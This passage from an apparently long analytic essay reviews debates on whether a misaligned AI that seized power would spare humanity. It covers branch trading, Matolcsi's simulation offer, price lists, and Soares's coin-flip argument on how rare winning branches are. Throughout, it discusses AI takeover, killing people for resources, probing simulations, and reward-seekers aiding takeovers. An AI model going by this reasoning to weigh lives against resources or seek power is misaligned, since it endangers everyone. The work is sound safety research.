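The motive could come from kindness or from trade. When asked in the comments how much of the estimate depended on each, Greenblatt answered "maybe 60% trade, 40% intrinsic," but wasn't sure of that either. Trade here includes not only the bargain with humans in winning branches but also compensation from aliens in other branches and from aliens the AI might one day meet, so the 85% doesn't estimate the chance that the bargain with humans works.

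Small motives do little to prevent deaths from the takeover itself or from AIs that want to kill. If payment prevented every death from industrial expansion but none from these other two causes, about 30% of people would still die on Greenblatt's figures, compared with 50% from all three causes. A much stronger motive could prevent more of these deaths. Greenblatt gives a 30% chance that the AIs care enough to give up more than a thousandth of their resources, which would be enough to cover the 0.1% drop in the earlier example.

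A reader of Redwood Research's notes accepted the reasoning but couldn't put the chance that the AI would care even a little above 10–15%, with only 1% coming from trade with humans in branches that solved alignment. The reader expected humanity's death, if it happened, to be overdetermined, leaving too few surviving branches to offer much. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with the reader's figure raises the chance that industry causes mass death from 25% to nearly 90%.

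Estimates like these also change a lot. One commenter in the 2023 thread under *But why would the AI kill us?* estimated a 50% chance that a misaligned takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered this to about 20%.

### Levin's reply

Levin's 2026 reply gives a more extreme spread of outcomes:

- a 29% chance that humanity goes extinct or that the AI keeps a tiny remnant in something like a zoo
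- an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people
- a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%.

These figures include futures with no takeover, so they can't be compared directly with Greenblatt's. Given a takeover, Levin's expected death toll is about 89% of people, compared with Greenblatt's 50%. Levin doesn't state the probability of a takeover, but the overall and takeover-only figures are consistent if it is around 37%.

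Levin expects few outcomes in between because societies tend to hold up until their defences fail and then collapse. Hospitals keep pandemic deaths down until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. Levin also compares the outcomes to airliner accidents. Most accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of impacts would kill half the passengers.

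If Levin is right, the bargain matters less than Greenblatt's figures suggest, because most people would die in the fight, when sparing them is expensive. Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh how many galaxies it would give up by sparing people. Levin says that when today's AI systems defy humans, they have usually slipped into a hallucinatory, psychotic or malicious persona. Such an AI might also do something ruinous to itself, and no payment would influence it.

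The airliner comparison doesn't settle much. An AI chooses how many people to kill, and it may gain nothing from killing more once it has disabled an army or a government. Greenblatt asks whether killing 90% of people would give an AI better odds than killing 30%.

### Slight caring and slight shares

A commenter under the notes also objected to Greenblatt's 85%, calling it a fallacy to assume that an agent that cares slightly about something will spend a small share of its resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than filling 1% of the pantry with apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with people in it, other things being equal, and still kill them for one more galaxy.

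At Ord's rate, a month's delay loses the AI a quarter of a galaxy on average, or about 25 billion stars if a galaxy has 100 billion. An AI that weighs people against stars would accept that delay to spare people only if it valued them more than those stars. The commenter thought this would require an extra feature in the AI's values, such as diminishing returns or a preference for variety.

Greenblatt denied assuming either, and said that the 85% referred to AIs willing to give up between a trillionth and a billionth of whatever they had. Many people seem to care in this way. Greenblatt argued that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The commenter still thought this was a poor guess about AIs produced by reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding what it does.

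The objection is serious if the AI's motive is kindness, but it doesn't apply to trade, which doesn't require the AI to care about people. If trade provides most of the motive, as Greenblatt tentatively thinks, much of the 85% still holds, provided the payers exist and the AI can predict them.

### The timing problem

An AI gives up the most by sparing people during the takeover, when it is also least able to predict the civilisation that would pay it to do so. At that point, it may be only somewhat more capable than the people it is fighting. The paying civilisation doesn't exist in the AI's branch and would be far more advanced than anything it has seen.

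The payers can predict the AI more easily than it can predict them, because they can study young AIs with all the computing power of a winning branch. But the trade needs prediction in both directions. If the young AI can't tell a civilisation that would pay from one that wouldn't, it treats people the same way in either case. Paying then doesn't get anyone spared, so the payers have no reason to pay. The AI can work this out too, so it expects no payment. In the 2024 thread, Greenblatt doubted that AIs deciding whether to kill people would predict well enough for the trade to work without commitments.

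Simple doubt about whether the winners would keep their word would do much less harm. One commenter supposed that a young AI would put the chance at 50%. Doubling the offer would make up for that, so in the earlier example the winners would give up 1.8% of their universe instead of 0.9%.

An AI in the middle of a takeover can't easily put off the fighting, because its enemies may use the time to shut it down. Once it has won, it loses little by waiting to kill people until it can predict better.

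### Promises and brain scans

People could try to solve the timing problem by promising now to pay. The AI would then need to know only that the promise existed and would hold, which is easier than working out how a distant civilisation reasons. A commenter in the 2024 thread thought a binding and well-specified commitment could work. But people here would be promising to pay AIs in other branches, so to be spared themselves, they would need humans or aliens elsewhere to have made the same promise.

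It's also unclear how anyone could make the promise binding. One commenter compared it to a child's vow to spend all of a future fortune on comic books and action figures, which the child would ignore as an adult. Matolcsi answered that an adult probably would honour a solemn childhood promise to spend one part in 100 million that way. That is plausible when the promised share only has to cover a year's delay, but much less plausible when it is 0.9% of everything the adult owns, as the takeover example requires.

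Other parties might also exploit a rigid promise through blackmail. Another commenter advised promising only to think carefully about the trade later. Matolcsi settled on a middle option, promising to pay unless a serious and currently unknown objection turned up. This is safer for the payers than a rigid promise, but it gives the AI less to rely on.

Brain scans would let the AI kill people during the takeover and bring them back later. They might help if the AI's industry were about to make Earth unlivable, but they are poorly suited to a war. The AI would have to scan people before they died, and bombs or a fast pandemic wouldn't leave enough time. It would also need scanning technology that it might not develop until after it had won.

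Even with the technology to scan people, the AI might save little by doing so. Greenblatt thinks the main burden is the delay while the AI rounds people up, which it would also face if it moved them into shelters. By this estimate, scanning people would be somewhere between no less burdensome and a thousand times less burdensome than keeping them physically alive. If a short delay could make the AI lose the war, it would have much the same reason to refuse to scan people as to refuse to shelter them.

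Whether a scan counts as survival also depends on consent and on what happens to the scan. In the notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt counts people as dead if the AI scans them without their consent and they wouldn't accept it on reflection. A commenter added that a scan nobody runs is equivalent to death. Greenblatt agreed, but expected that an AI with any motive to run the scans would do so, because running them would take so few resources. Another commenter pointed out that many people, including religious people who expect their souls to live on, might find being scanned and traded to aliens more frightening than dying.

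## Ten planets for one: Matolcsi's 2024 offer

The offer in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* requires a young AI to predict much less about the civilisation that would reward it. The AI only has to suspect that its world is a simulation run by people who solved alignment and want to see how it treats humans.

### How the offer works

Matolcsi's plan starts in a branch where humanity has built an aligned AI and taken over a large part of the universe. It then goes as follows:

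1. The winners simulate many societies that are about to build powerful AI.
2. In some of these simulations, a misaligned AI takes over.
3. That AI prevents anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leaves people unharmed.
4. It rewrites its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
5. The winners check its work, reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. It can use these as it likes, as long as it doesn't torture sentient beings.

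If the AI harms people instead, the winners stop it and at best give it a server to run on. They do the same if it starts testing whether it is in a simulation before it has rewritten its code. Such tests might include building much smarter successors or colonising space on a large scale, which would force the simulators to model far more of the universe.

The AI must bind itself early, while it still doubts that its world is real. If the world is real, the AI can go on to conquer the universe, and the more it conquers, the less likely it will seem that anyone is simulating all of it. By then it will already have made itself unable to harm people. Rewriting its own goals that reliably would be hard, and Matolcsi lets the AI take as long as it needs.

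The simulation only has to fool an AI that is just clever enough to take over. Matolcsi expects a software simulation to be good enough, since the winners could interfere with the AI's sensors and even its thinking. If it isn't, they could let life evolve on real planets under a sky of fake stars.

In 2022, Soares saw no particular reason to expect simulators to reward a paperclip maximiser for being nice to people. Matolcsi answers that a young AI would consider who might want to simulate Earth at this point in history, and that humanity's successful descendants are an obvious candidate. Matolcsi published the proposal mainly to give such an AI evidence that some people really want to make the offer.

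A commenter objected that by this logic people should already be appeasing simulators descended from crows, whales or elephants. The reply was that crows never worried about losing a war with primates, whereas many of humanity's descendants would remember fearing for their families.

The winners' ethics also limit what they can simulate. Matolcsi wants every being they create to end up glad that it existed, and would rather have actors or unconscious imitations play the humans. But if the winners refused to simulate conscious AIs, a conscious AI would know that its world was real. An AI whose existence was constant misery might also conclude that its world was real, because decent people wouldn't have created such a mind in a simulation. It might then kill everyone. Matolcsi would accept that risk rather than create miserable minds to prevent it.

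### The price list

Ten planets is the basic payment. Matolcsi also says what other outcomes would be worth:

| What the AI does | Payment |
|---|---|
| Leaves people alone on Earth | 10 planets |
| Kills some people while taking over | 10 planets, minus a deduction in proportion to the number killed |
| Permanently leaves some people alive and free | at least 2 planets |
| Finds it necessary to kill everyone physically, but runs their uploaded minds | 2 planets, if the uploads are conscious in much the same way |
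| Also improves Earth in ways the winners approve of and its inhabitants don't really mind | 10 more planets |

One improvement might be to end animal suffering without bothering people too much. The AI would have to guess what its simulators wanted, but Matolcsi thinks this is much like guessing which answers would earn a reward in training. The AI should expect to deal only with people who hold principles similar to Matolcsi's, not with Matolcsi personally.

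The AI would lose very little for each person it killed. Ten Earth-sized planets divided among about eight billion people come to roughly 1,300 cubic kilometres of rock per person. If the deduction is strictly proportional, the payment also falls to the two-planet minimum once the AI has killed 80% of humanity. It can then kill almost everyone who is left without losing anything more, provided that some people survive. Payers who wanted to protect the last fifth of humanity would need a different scale.

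### Counting copies

Suppose each winning branch runs N simulations that the AI can't tell from a real takeover. The simulated takeovers then have a total weight of w × N, and the real ones have a weight of m. If the AI gives equal weight to every copy of itself within a branch, the chance that it is in a simulation is

w × N / (w × N + m).

An example in the thread has evolved life succeeding in half of all branches and running two simulations each time. The AI should then think it has a two-thirds chance of being in a simulation. If it spares people, it gains ten planets in that case and gives up one planet otherwise, for an average gain of

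(2/3 × 10) − (1/3 × 1) ≈ 6.3 planets.

If winning branches were only one in a thousand, each would need to run about 2,000 simulations to give the AI the same odds. Matolcsi suggests running more simulations if success turns out to have been unlikely.

Extra simulations look like a cheap way to improve the winners' bargaining position, but each comes with a promise of ten more planets. Suppose instead that each winning branch has a fixed budget of F planets to divide among its N copies of the AI. Each copy gets F / N, so the AI at least breaks even if

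w × N × (F / N) ≥ m × 1.

N cancels because doubling the number of copies doubles the odds that the AI is in a simulation but halves what each copy receives. This leaves w × F ≥ m, which is the break-even condition again, with the payment and the cost measured in planets and d equal to 1.

The simulations could still persuade an AI that follows causal decision theory and so ignores payments in other branches. If its own world might be a simulation, sparing people might directly cause someone to give it ten planets. Matolcsi thinks plenty of humans reason causally and that the first AI to take over might too. One commenter doubted that an AI open to such arguments would ever manage to take over, since anyone could exploit it.

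Matolcsi has several ideas for making the AI more optimistic about being in a simulation. The winners could simulate civilisations even less coordinated than the real one, so that the AI suspects there are more competent ones outside. They could simulate a smaller universe, which would suggest that the real one was much larger. They could also tamper with the AI's reasoning whenever it tried to estimate humanity's chances, so that an AI in the real world couldn't trust a low estimate. Matolcsi isn't sure that this last idea would be ethical. A commenter thought the ideas would matter only if the AI followed causal decision theory or was otherwise "dumb about decision theory".

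### A trillion simulations in a billionth of reality

Soares attacked the reliance on copies with an extreme example. In it, humanity survives in only one billionth of reality, but the survivors run a trillion simulations of the AI and expect it to conclude that it is 1,000 times more likely to be in a simulation than in the real world.

An AI that wants to turn as much of reality as possible into tiny molecular spirals can decide whether to seize the universe without knowing which copy it is. It can compare the total number of spirals if all its copies seize the universe with the total if they all hold back. The AI gets nearly all of reality if they seize it, but at most the billionth of reality that the survivors own if they hold back, however many copies the survivors run.

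This objection assumed that the AI would have to give up the whole universe. Greenblatt pointed out that it only had to avoid killing people when doing so took few resources. In a correction, Soares admitted to not having read the proposal carefully enough and accepted that the deal was worthwhile for the AI if it gave up only one planet. Soares still maintained that the simulations, and their number, added nothing. Greenblatt's two-universe version, which gives the AI 1 part in a million, doesn't need simulations.

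The correction makes an enormous difference if a planet is really all the AI gives up. A trillion copies at ten planets each would cost the survivors ten trillion planets, or about as many as there are stars in 100 galaxies. Averaged over all of reality, that is 10,000 planets for each one the AI forgoes. But sparing people may also delay the AI, and that costs far more:

| What the AI gives up | Payment needed if winning branches are one in a billion |
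|---|---|
| The whole universe | a billion universes |
| A year's delay, at Matolcsi's ceiling of 1 in 100 million | ten universes |
| A year's delay, no rivals | about 18% of a universe |
| A month's delay, no rivals | about 1.5% of a universe |
| One planet | a billion planets |

So Soares was right to withdraw the objection to a price of one planet, but at Matolcsi's ceiling for a year's delay, the same survivors would again be unable to pay.

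The number of simulations does matter to an AI that cares about what its copies experience and gives each copy weight. Soares thinks such an AI would see the offer as a threat and ignore it. The simulators would have no reason to create the copies if they knew the AI would refuse, and its experiences would be better overall if they had never made the offer.

Matolcsi denies that this is a threat, since even the copies that refuse get a comfortable retirement on a server. Whether he is right may depend on how the AI combines its copies' experiences. If it adds them up, a trillion pleasant retirements are a gain. If it averages them, the retirements could be a loss, because the retired copies would far outnumber the one that got a whole universe. Greenblatt agreed that simulating an AI of this kind could amount to a threat and set the case aside.

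### From ten planets to one part in ten million

Ten planets is a poor offer to an AI that has to wait. At Ord's rate, three galaxies become unreachable each year. Assuming 100 billion stars per galaxy and one planet per star, that is roughly ten planets every millisecond, so the original payment would compensate a patient AI for a delay of about that length.

Matolcsi recognises the problem later in the post and switches from a number of planets to a share of the universe. If a simulated AI cared about delay, the winners would find out how much it expected to lose and promise it significantly more. Matolcsi has in mind a share of 1 part in 10 million, while a year's delay would lose the AI at most 1 part in 100 million. The payment is still ten times what the AI gives up, but both amounts are now vastly larger.

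One ten-millionth of the reachable universe is about 2,000 galaxies. If rivals on every side confined each winner to a sphere 100 million light years in radius, the same fraction of that sphere would be about 45 million stars.

Paying the AI ten times what it gives up leaves a smaller margin than it seems to, because the AI collects only in winning branches. At Matolcsi's ceiling, the AI breaks even only if winning branches are at least a tenth as common as losing ones, or about 9% of the total. If there are no rivals, about 1 branch in 550 is enough for a year's delay, and about 1 in 6,600 for a month's.

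Matolcsi doesn't say how the other amounts on the list should change. If they all rose in proportion, the two-planet minimum would become 2 parts in 100 million. Under the same ceiling, the AI would find that worth accepting only if winning branches made up at least a third of the total. An AI that had already killed most of humanity might therefore have too little reason to spare the survivors.

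The planet figures were not meant to be exact, and Matolcsi calls ten "obviously a made-up number." A commenter who mostly agreed with the proposal thought it probably wouldn't work as written, because the right payment for each copy depends on how many copies there are, but expected decent results from a total payment of around 1 part in 10 million.

### When the AI runs its own simulations

One commenter pointed out that a misaligned AI could also simulate its own early life many times after wiping out humanity. A young AI would then be more likely to be in one of these simulations than in one run by humans, so it could do as it pleased.

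Suppose humans win with probability p and run s simulations whenever they do. The AI wants its younger self to think there is only a small chance, p′, that humans are running its world. The human simulations have a total weight of p × s. If p is small, the AI's own have a weight of roughly n, where n is the number it runs after each victory. It therefore needs about

n = s × p / p′.

The worse humanity's chances of winning are, the fewer simulations the AI needs to run to be confident that humans aren't running its world. For example, if humans win one time in a thousand and run a million simulations, the AI needs only about 100,000 to be 99% sure.

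The commenter concluded that humans would have to spend about c / p on simulations and payments, which is the break-even payment when humans rarely win and the AI can use all of it. The commenter also doubted that either side would need to run the simulations. If Alice would almost certainly win a fight with Bob over a chocolate pie, they might agree to give Bob a small slice in proportion to his chance of winning. Simulating each other wouldn't make the slice any larger. Humanity's slice might be enough to keep it alive for a billion years, or for only one year.

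Greenblatt thought 1 part in 100 million of expected resources should be enough to keep people from being killed. Another reply was that running the simulations would take few resources compared with compensating the AIs inside them. Some humans would give far more than one planet to save Earth, and an AI that values resources linearly has no reason to outbid them, because it would gain nothing by giving more than one planet for another.

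A paperclip maximiser also can't bribe its younger self with paperclips. It would have turned its planets into paperclips anyway, so promising them to a simulated copy adds nothing to the total. Humans would otherwise have used their planets for something else, so their payment increases the total. For an AI that adds up resources across branches, its own simulations therefore don't change how attractive the human offer is.

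### AIs that mainly want to survive

Some AIs might want only to survive, to protect their reward signal, or to finish a large but limited project. More planets mean little to them, so the winners would pay in chances of survival instead. In return, they would ask for much more than Earth:

| What the simulated AI does | Chance that the winners let it survive or reach its goal |
|---|---|
| Hands power to a successor aligned with humanity | 100% |
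| Keeps power but guarantees people's safety and freedom on Earth | 50% |
| Harms people unnecessarily | at most 25% |

The successor could include a safeguard that protected the original AI and left it room to finish its project. Matolcsi gives even an uncooperative AI some chance of survival so that it gains from having been created, partly for moral reasons and partly so that the offer doesn't count as a threat. To avoid rewarding takeovers, if a capable AI chooses not to scheme and lets people train it to be aligned, the winners save a copy from before the training changed its values. They later revive the copy and reward it at least as well as an AI that took over and then handed power back.

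Suppose an AI puts the chance that it is in a human simulation at q. Handing over power raises its chance of survival there from 50% to 100%. In the real world, it lowers its chance of survival by some amount h, because the successor might fail to protect it. If survival is all it cares about, it should hand over power when

0.5 × q ≥ (1 − q) × h.

The AI should accept a drop of up to 5.6 percentage points in its real chance of survival if q is 10%, and up to about half a point if q is 1%. In the earlier example, an AI with linear value would accept a drop of only about 1 in 90 million.

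For this kind of AI, the number of copies does matter. Winners can raise q by running more simulations, and they need little more than a server for each copy that cooperates. People in the losing branches get a universe under an aligned AI, whereas the original deal would have left them only Earth.

But an AI like this could also improve its odds by simulating itself. Take w = 0.1 and m = 0.9, and suppose each winning branch runs nine simulations, so that half the AI's copies, by weight, are in human simulations. If the AI keeps power and spares people, 75% of its copies survive. If it hands over power, nearly all of them do. But if it keeps power and runs 100 simulations of its own early history in each losing branch, letting every copy in them survive, the share rises to 99.5%, and handing over power would gain it only half a percentage point.

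Matolcsi raises this strategy and admits not knowing how to reason about it. Even if the AI adopted it, sparing Earth could still be worthwhile for it. In the example, killing people would reduce the share of copies that survive by about a quarter of a percentage point, and an AI with such modest goals would gain hardly anything from using the planet.

In the comments, Matolcsi became more doubtful that an AI would hand over the universe. If simulations can sway it, other civilisations and AIs can use them too, and each could ask for something different. One commenter expected them to compete until nobody could influence the AI by offering only a little in return. Matolcsi agreed that this part of the plan would probably fail, and that it depended on the AI not following updateless decision theory. Matolcsi still saw some chance that such an AI would think of human simulators first.

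### Reward-seeking AIs and other bidders

AIs that take few resources to satisfy have since received more attention. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) discusses AIs whose misaligned motives centre on doing well in training and evaluations. One example is a reward-seeker, which cares only about the reward for what it is currently doing. Humans could give many of these AIs nearly everything they wanted with very few resources.

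Others, including humans trying to seize power and other misaligned AIs, could get these AIs' help for just as little. In the article, Alex Mallen suggests that these AIs might respond even to "remote incentives", which outsiders could offer without infiltrating the AI project. Mallen had already discussed the subject in *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (2026), a post that links to Matolcsi's proposal.

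These incentives could also work against people. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) speculates that some AIs might help with a takeover because they expect the AIs that gain power to reward them afterwards. This resembles Matolcsi's offer, except that misaligned AIs would give the reward.

Matolcsi's ten planets would be the wrong thing to offer a pure reward-seeker. Many AIs of this kind don't care what happens years later, so simulators would have to raise the reward for the current task instead. Developers can do that themselves, without help from another branch. Redwood Research suggests that if an AI's goals take few resources to satisfy, developers should give it most of what it wants for as long as it appears to cooperate. It also warns that a sufficiently capable AI might still take over if that became the most reliable way to secure even a goal that takes very few resources.

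## Seventy-five coin flips: Soares's case that winning branches are too rare

However the winners make their offer, it is worth less to the AI the smaller w is, where w is the share of branches with any winners. Most examples so far have assumed that w is one in ten. Soares thinks it could be so small that the winners couldn't buy people in the losing branches a single star.

### The price of a star

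Soares made this argument in 2022, after a reader suggested that branches where humanity solved alignment could pay for the ones where it failed. The reader thought the two kinds of branch should have roughly comparable weight unless alignment was impossible. Soares answered that a branch's weight falls exponentially with the number of lucky breaks it needs. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* quotes Soares's example, in which humanity was 75 even-odds quantum events away from victory. In that case, the survivors could hardly buy the losers one star, even with everything they owned.

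An even-odds quantum event works like a coin flip that comes up heads in half of all branches. Two heads in a row occur in a quarter of branches, and ten in a row in about a thousandth. If victory takes 75 heads in a row, then

w = 1 / 2^75 ≈ 1 / (3.8 × 10^22).

If the winners offered the AI everything they had (f = 1), the offer would average one part in 3.8 × 10^22 of a universe. That is between 0.03 and 2.6 stars on Ord's count of the stars in reach.

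Soares explained in 2024 that 75 was the number of flips at which the survivors can no longer afford a star, not an estimate of humanity's odds. The remark was about an extreme case in which people have already seen the skies darken and heard the self-replicating factories coming. Soares wanted to start from that extreme and ask how far back in time the odds improve.

### Being unsure when the branches agree

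Plenty of people who worry about AI give humanity a 20% or 50% chance of solving alignment, a number that is easy to mistake for w. One commenter in the 2024 thread used such an estimate as w, putting the chance that someone builds an aligned AI at about 10%, give or take a factor of ten, and concluding that the exchange rate would be ten planets for one.

Soares objects that a person's doubt may concern something that is the same in every branch. Someone can reasonably give more than a one-in-a-billion chance that physicists are wrong about the speed of light being a limit, without believing that one photon in every billion breaks it. Similarly, someone might be unsure whether alignment is easy enough for a bumbling civilisation to solve or far too hard for it. The answer depends on facts of computer science, which don't vary from branch to branch.

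Suppose alignment looks equally likely to be easy or hard, and that humanity wins in 95% of branches if it is easy and in one in 2^75 if it is hard. Humanity's chance of winning is then 47.5%, but the actual share of winning branches is either 95% or nearly zero. A takeover is strong evidence that alignment was hard, since it happens in nearly every branch if alignment is hard and in only 5% if it is easy. An AI that has just taken over should therefore lower its probability that alignment was easy from 50% to about 5%. If it then confirms that alignment was hard, the winners would each have to pay it about 380 trillion universes to make up for the 1 in 100 million of a universe it gives up in each branch where it spares humanity.

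An AI that follows updateless decision theory might get a very different answer, because it chooses the policy that looked best before it learned any of this. For that AI, w is 0.475 and m is 0.525, so a payment of 1.1 parts in 100 million is enough. But the winners would also have to set aside what they have learned. Once they know that alignment was easy, they can protect the 5% of branches that lost for about a twentieth of that payment, and the rest would go towards saving people in a world they now know was never possible.

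James Faville argued in the 2024 thread that AIs would often accept such terms, and that the earlier, less informed estimate of humanity's chances would therefore matter more than 2^-75. Faville conceded that buyers of insurance have a reason to be choosier, since they want to end up safe and a partner who turns out not to exist is of little use to them.

Another commenter thought an AI would have to gather evidence, such as how intelligent humans are, before it could conclude that they never solve alignment, so the winners could reward it for committing before it gathered that evidence. This fits Matolcsi's proposal, which requires the AI to commit early. The reply was that superintelligences trading with each other can take as long as they like to work out the facts, and an AI that has done so will use the measure of winning branches, as Soares does.

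### How many flips each price allows

A star is an unusually small thing to ask for, since a patient AI would lose far more from even a month's delay. So the deal fails long before victory requires 75 flips.

If victory takes b flips, then w is 2^-b, and the break-even condition becomes

2^-b × f × d ≥ m × c.

Moving everything except the power of two to the other side gives 2^b ≤ (f × d) / (m × c). Taking logarithms to base 2,

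b ≤ log2( (f × d) / (m × c) ).

With d = 1 and m close to 1, the right-hand side simplifies to log2(f / c), where f / c is the number of losing branches in which each winning branch can compensate the AI for sparing people. If the winners spend everything and sparing people takes 1 part in 100 million of the AI's resources, each winning branch can cover 100 million losing ones, and log2(100,000,000) is about 27.

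When winning branches are fairly common, m is noticeably less than 1. Replacing it with 1 − w turns the limit into log2(1 + f / c), which gives these figures:

| What the AI gives up | Winners pay everything | Winners pay 1 in 1,000 | Winners pay 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 75 flips | 65 | 52 |
| A month's delay, no rivals | 36 | 26 | 13 |
| A year's delay, no rivals | 32 | 22 | 9 |
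| A year's delay, at Matolcsi's ceiling of 1 in 100 million | 27 | 17 | 3 |
| A thousandth of its chance of taking over | 10 | 1 | none |

The last column is the share that Matolcsi thinks people would readily set aside. One part in 1,000 is the most that the civilisations in one of Greenblatt's examples would give up to avoid dying out.

Soares therefore needs far fewer than 75 flips. If the winners give the AI 1 part in 10 million and a year's delay loses it 1 part in 100 million, four flips are enough to make the deal a net loss for the AI. Increasing the payment tenfold allows only 3.3 more flips, and spending half of it on things the AI doesn't want takes one away.

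The formula also assumes that only one sequence of flips leads to victory, but there could be many, and each would add to w. If a thousand different sequences of 75 flips all led to an aligned AI, w would be a thousand times larger, equivalent to needing about 65 flips instead of 75. Reducing the number to 27 would take about 280 trillion winning sequences, which is only about one in 130 million of all possible sequences. Soares wonders how many flips it would have taken in the 1880s to replace Hitler with a charismatic statesman who loved science and had just the right influence on the culture, and how many such routes there are, and admits to having no idea. Nobody in the thread offers a count, and the length of the shortest route gives a minimum for w but little indication of its actual size.

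### The argument from one person's work

Matolcsi and Greenblatt tried to show that w must be much larger than 2^-75 by pointing to Soares's own career. Soares works on AI risk, presumably believing that this makes some difference. But whether Soares or a less capable sibling was born depended on tiny physical events at conception. Matolcsi argued that if quantum events over the past 50 years could change the chance of success by no more than 2^-75, then Soares's life's work couldn't change it by more than that, and buying bed nets against malaria would do more good.

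Greenblatt put numbers on this. Suppose that without Soares the risk of an AI takeover would be higher by 1 in 10 billion, an effect so small that anything much smaller would be surprising in someone who chose this work. Suppose also that Soares's birth, or that of someone equally useful, turned on a single quantum coin flip about 35 years ago. (Greenblatt made up the age.) Half of the branches since then contain such a person, and in those branches humanity must win at least 1 time in 10 billion. Over all the branches,

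w ≥ 1/2 × 1/10,000,000,000 = 1 in 20 billion,

or about 2^-34. This is more than a trillion times larger than 2^-75.

The argument doesn't depend much on the single flip. Even if the person's existence had taken 40 flips, w would still be above 2^-75. Greenblatt also tried starting only ten years back, after Soares was born. Perhaps ten flips could change the weather or prevent an illness, giving Soares one more week of work. A week is about a thousandth of a 20-year career, so it would lower the risk by about 1 in 10 trillion. Allowing for the ten flips, w is at least 1 in 10^16, or about 2^-53.

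Neither lower bound is high enough to give the trade much support. At 1 in 20 billion, the winners would have to give up about 30% of their universe to make up for a month's delay, and making up for a year's delay would take more than they have. Greenblatt calls a survival rate of about 1 in 10 billion "rough from a trade perspective," and Matolcsi says much the same of 1 in a billion. But both think the true rate is higher.

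Greenblatt also points out a gap in the argument. The 1 in 10 billion is an average over different views of how hard alignment is, and Soares's work helps a lot on some of them and hardly at all on others. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the outcome is still open and the work raises the winning share by 1 in 100 million, and a 99% chance that Earth is doomed and the work makes no difference. The average effect is 1 in 10 billion, as Greenblatt assumed, yet if Earth is doomed, w could be 2^-75 or even zero. People in a doomed branch need the bound to hold in their own case, but the argument only establishes it for the average. Greenblatt wasn't sure how to repair the argument but thought it was roughly right.

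Soares's answer relies on this gap. The work is worth doing because of the worlds where Soares's choices affect the odds, however hopeless the others may be. Soares also asked whether someone in a fully deterministic universe should give up on saving it. In that universe w is either 0 or 1, and nobody's work changes it by a quantum coin flip, but a person who doesn't know which value it has still has good reason to try.

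I think this answer succeeds against the bed nets, but it also makes Soares's figure less certain.

It commits Soares to the view that the share of winning branches is well above 2^-75 in some worlds that are still possible, and he agreed when Matolcsi pressed him.

Matolcsi ran a similar calculation over a single year. In any year, someone as important to the field as Soares has at least a 0.1% chance of dying, falling seriously ill or losing a career to scandal, and smaller setbacks are common. A branch luckier than 90% of the others might therefore get a hundredth of a year more of such work than a typical branch. If w is 2^-75 overall, the luckiest tenth of branches can win at most ten times as often, which is about 2^-72. A hundredth of a year's work is then worth at most 2^-72, and a full year's at most about 2^-65. (Matolcsi gives a looser limit of 2^-62.)

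Even that wouldn't necessarily make bed nets the better choice. If each of 10^22 stars could support ten billion people, a 2^-65 chance of securing all the stars would be worth more than two trillion lives on average. Matolcsi accepts that the work could still be worthwhile at these odds because the stakes are so large, and would recommend working on malaria instead only if the chance were more like 2^-100. Another commenter compared the work to voting, which can be worthwhile even if no single vote decides the election.

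### How far back the branches split

The share of winning branches also depends on how long ago they split off from a doomed world. Few that split off last week will have escaped its fate. More of those that split off a century ago may have won, because they have had time to produce different people, governments and research.

Soares had written of branches splitting at the "last minute," which Matolcsi at first took to mean the last 60 seconds. Soares meant whatever date would still leave the same people on both sides, and people disagree about which date that is. Greenblatt suggested that someone who cares about genetic copies could go back to their own birth, and someone who cares about life experiences perhaps to the age of 16. A friend of Soares has a much stricter standard. After losing a quantum coin flip for a treat, the friend mourned that a different person would get to eat it.

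Soares's estimates depend on when the flips start. Once the factories are coming, 75 flips would very likely not be enough to save anyone. If Earth is doomed and the flips start today, Soares's best guess is that they still wouldn't be enough, though Soares hadn't thought about it in detail and was open to argument. If they had started 50 years ago, they very likely would have been enough, because 75 flips could change which people were born many times over.

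Matolcsi thinks the world is too chaotic for the outcome to be so firmly settled even five years ahead. For example, a nuclear attack on Taiwan could halt chip development, and in the meantime El Salvador's president could hear a good pitch for designer babies and legalise the experiments. Soares replied that a ratio of 2^75 between losing and winning branches wouldn't be that shocking. It would mean only that changing the result would have taken more than "a few epileptic seizures and a well-placed thunderstorm."

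Matolcsi also sees no reason to start the count now instead of 200 years ago. The winners don't have to be the same people as us, only similar enough that a proposal written in our branch is evidence that someone in theirs would think of it too. Matolcsi expects most human civilisations to be unsure about alignment before they build AI, which would give even the successful ones a motive to make the offer.

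But an earlier starting point also means more losers, because every population that has split off since then and lost to an AI becomes a candidate for rescue. Soares describes a scale that runs from the people who actually died to all evolved life. Almost nobody survives to pay at the first end, while the many survivors at the second have "rather a lot of fools to pay for."

Matolcsi thinks only the ratio of winning to losing branches matters. This is true for the AI, since the break-even condition contains w and m but no dates. But the date matters to the payers, because m includes only the branches where they want people spared.

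Suppose, as Matolcsi does at one point, that the share of winning branches is 2^-75 counting from now but was 1 in a million counting from 40 years ago. Each winning branch then has about a million losing ones to save. At Matolcsi's upper limit for a year's delay, saving them all takes about 1% of the winners' universe. If the winners will spend only 1 part in 10 million, each winning branch can save ten losing ones. Splitting that amount among all million would make every offer far too small to accept, so the winners have to choose, and Soares expects them to favour the populations most like their own.

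Greenblatt thinks the loss of sympathy would be modest over a few decades. Many people are over 50, so they exist on both sides of a split 35 years ago and would care about their other selves and their children. Greenblatt guesses that they would care less than after a very recent split, but probably by less than a factor of ten. A tenfold drop in what the winners will pay is equivalent to adding 3.3 flips. In Greenblatt's example, going back 35 years reduces the number of flips needed from 75 to at most 34, which far outweighs the loss of sympathy. Adding the 3.3 flips still brings the total to about 37, one more than the limit for even a month's delay, assuming the winners would pay everything if not for the lost sympathy.

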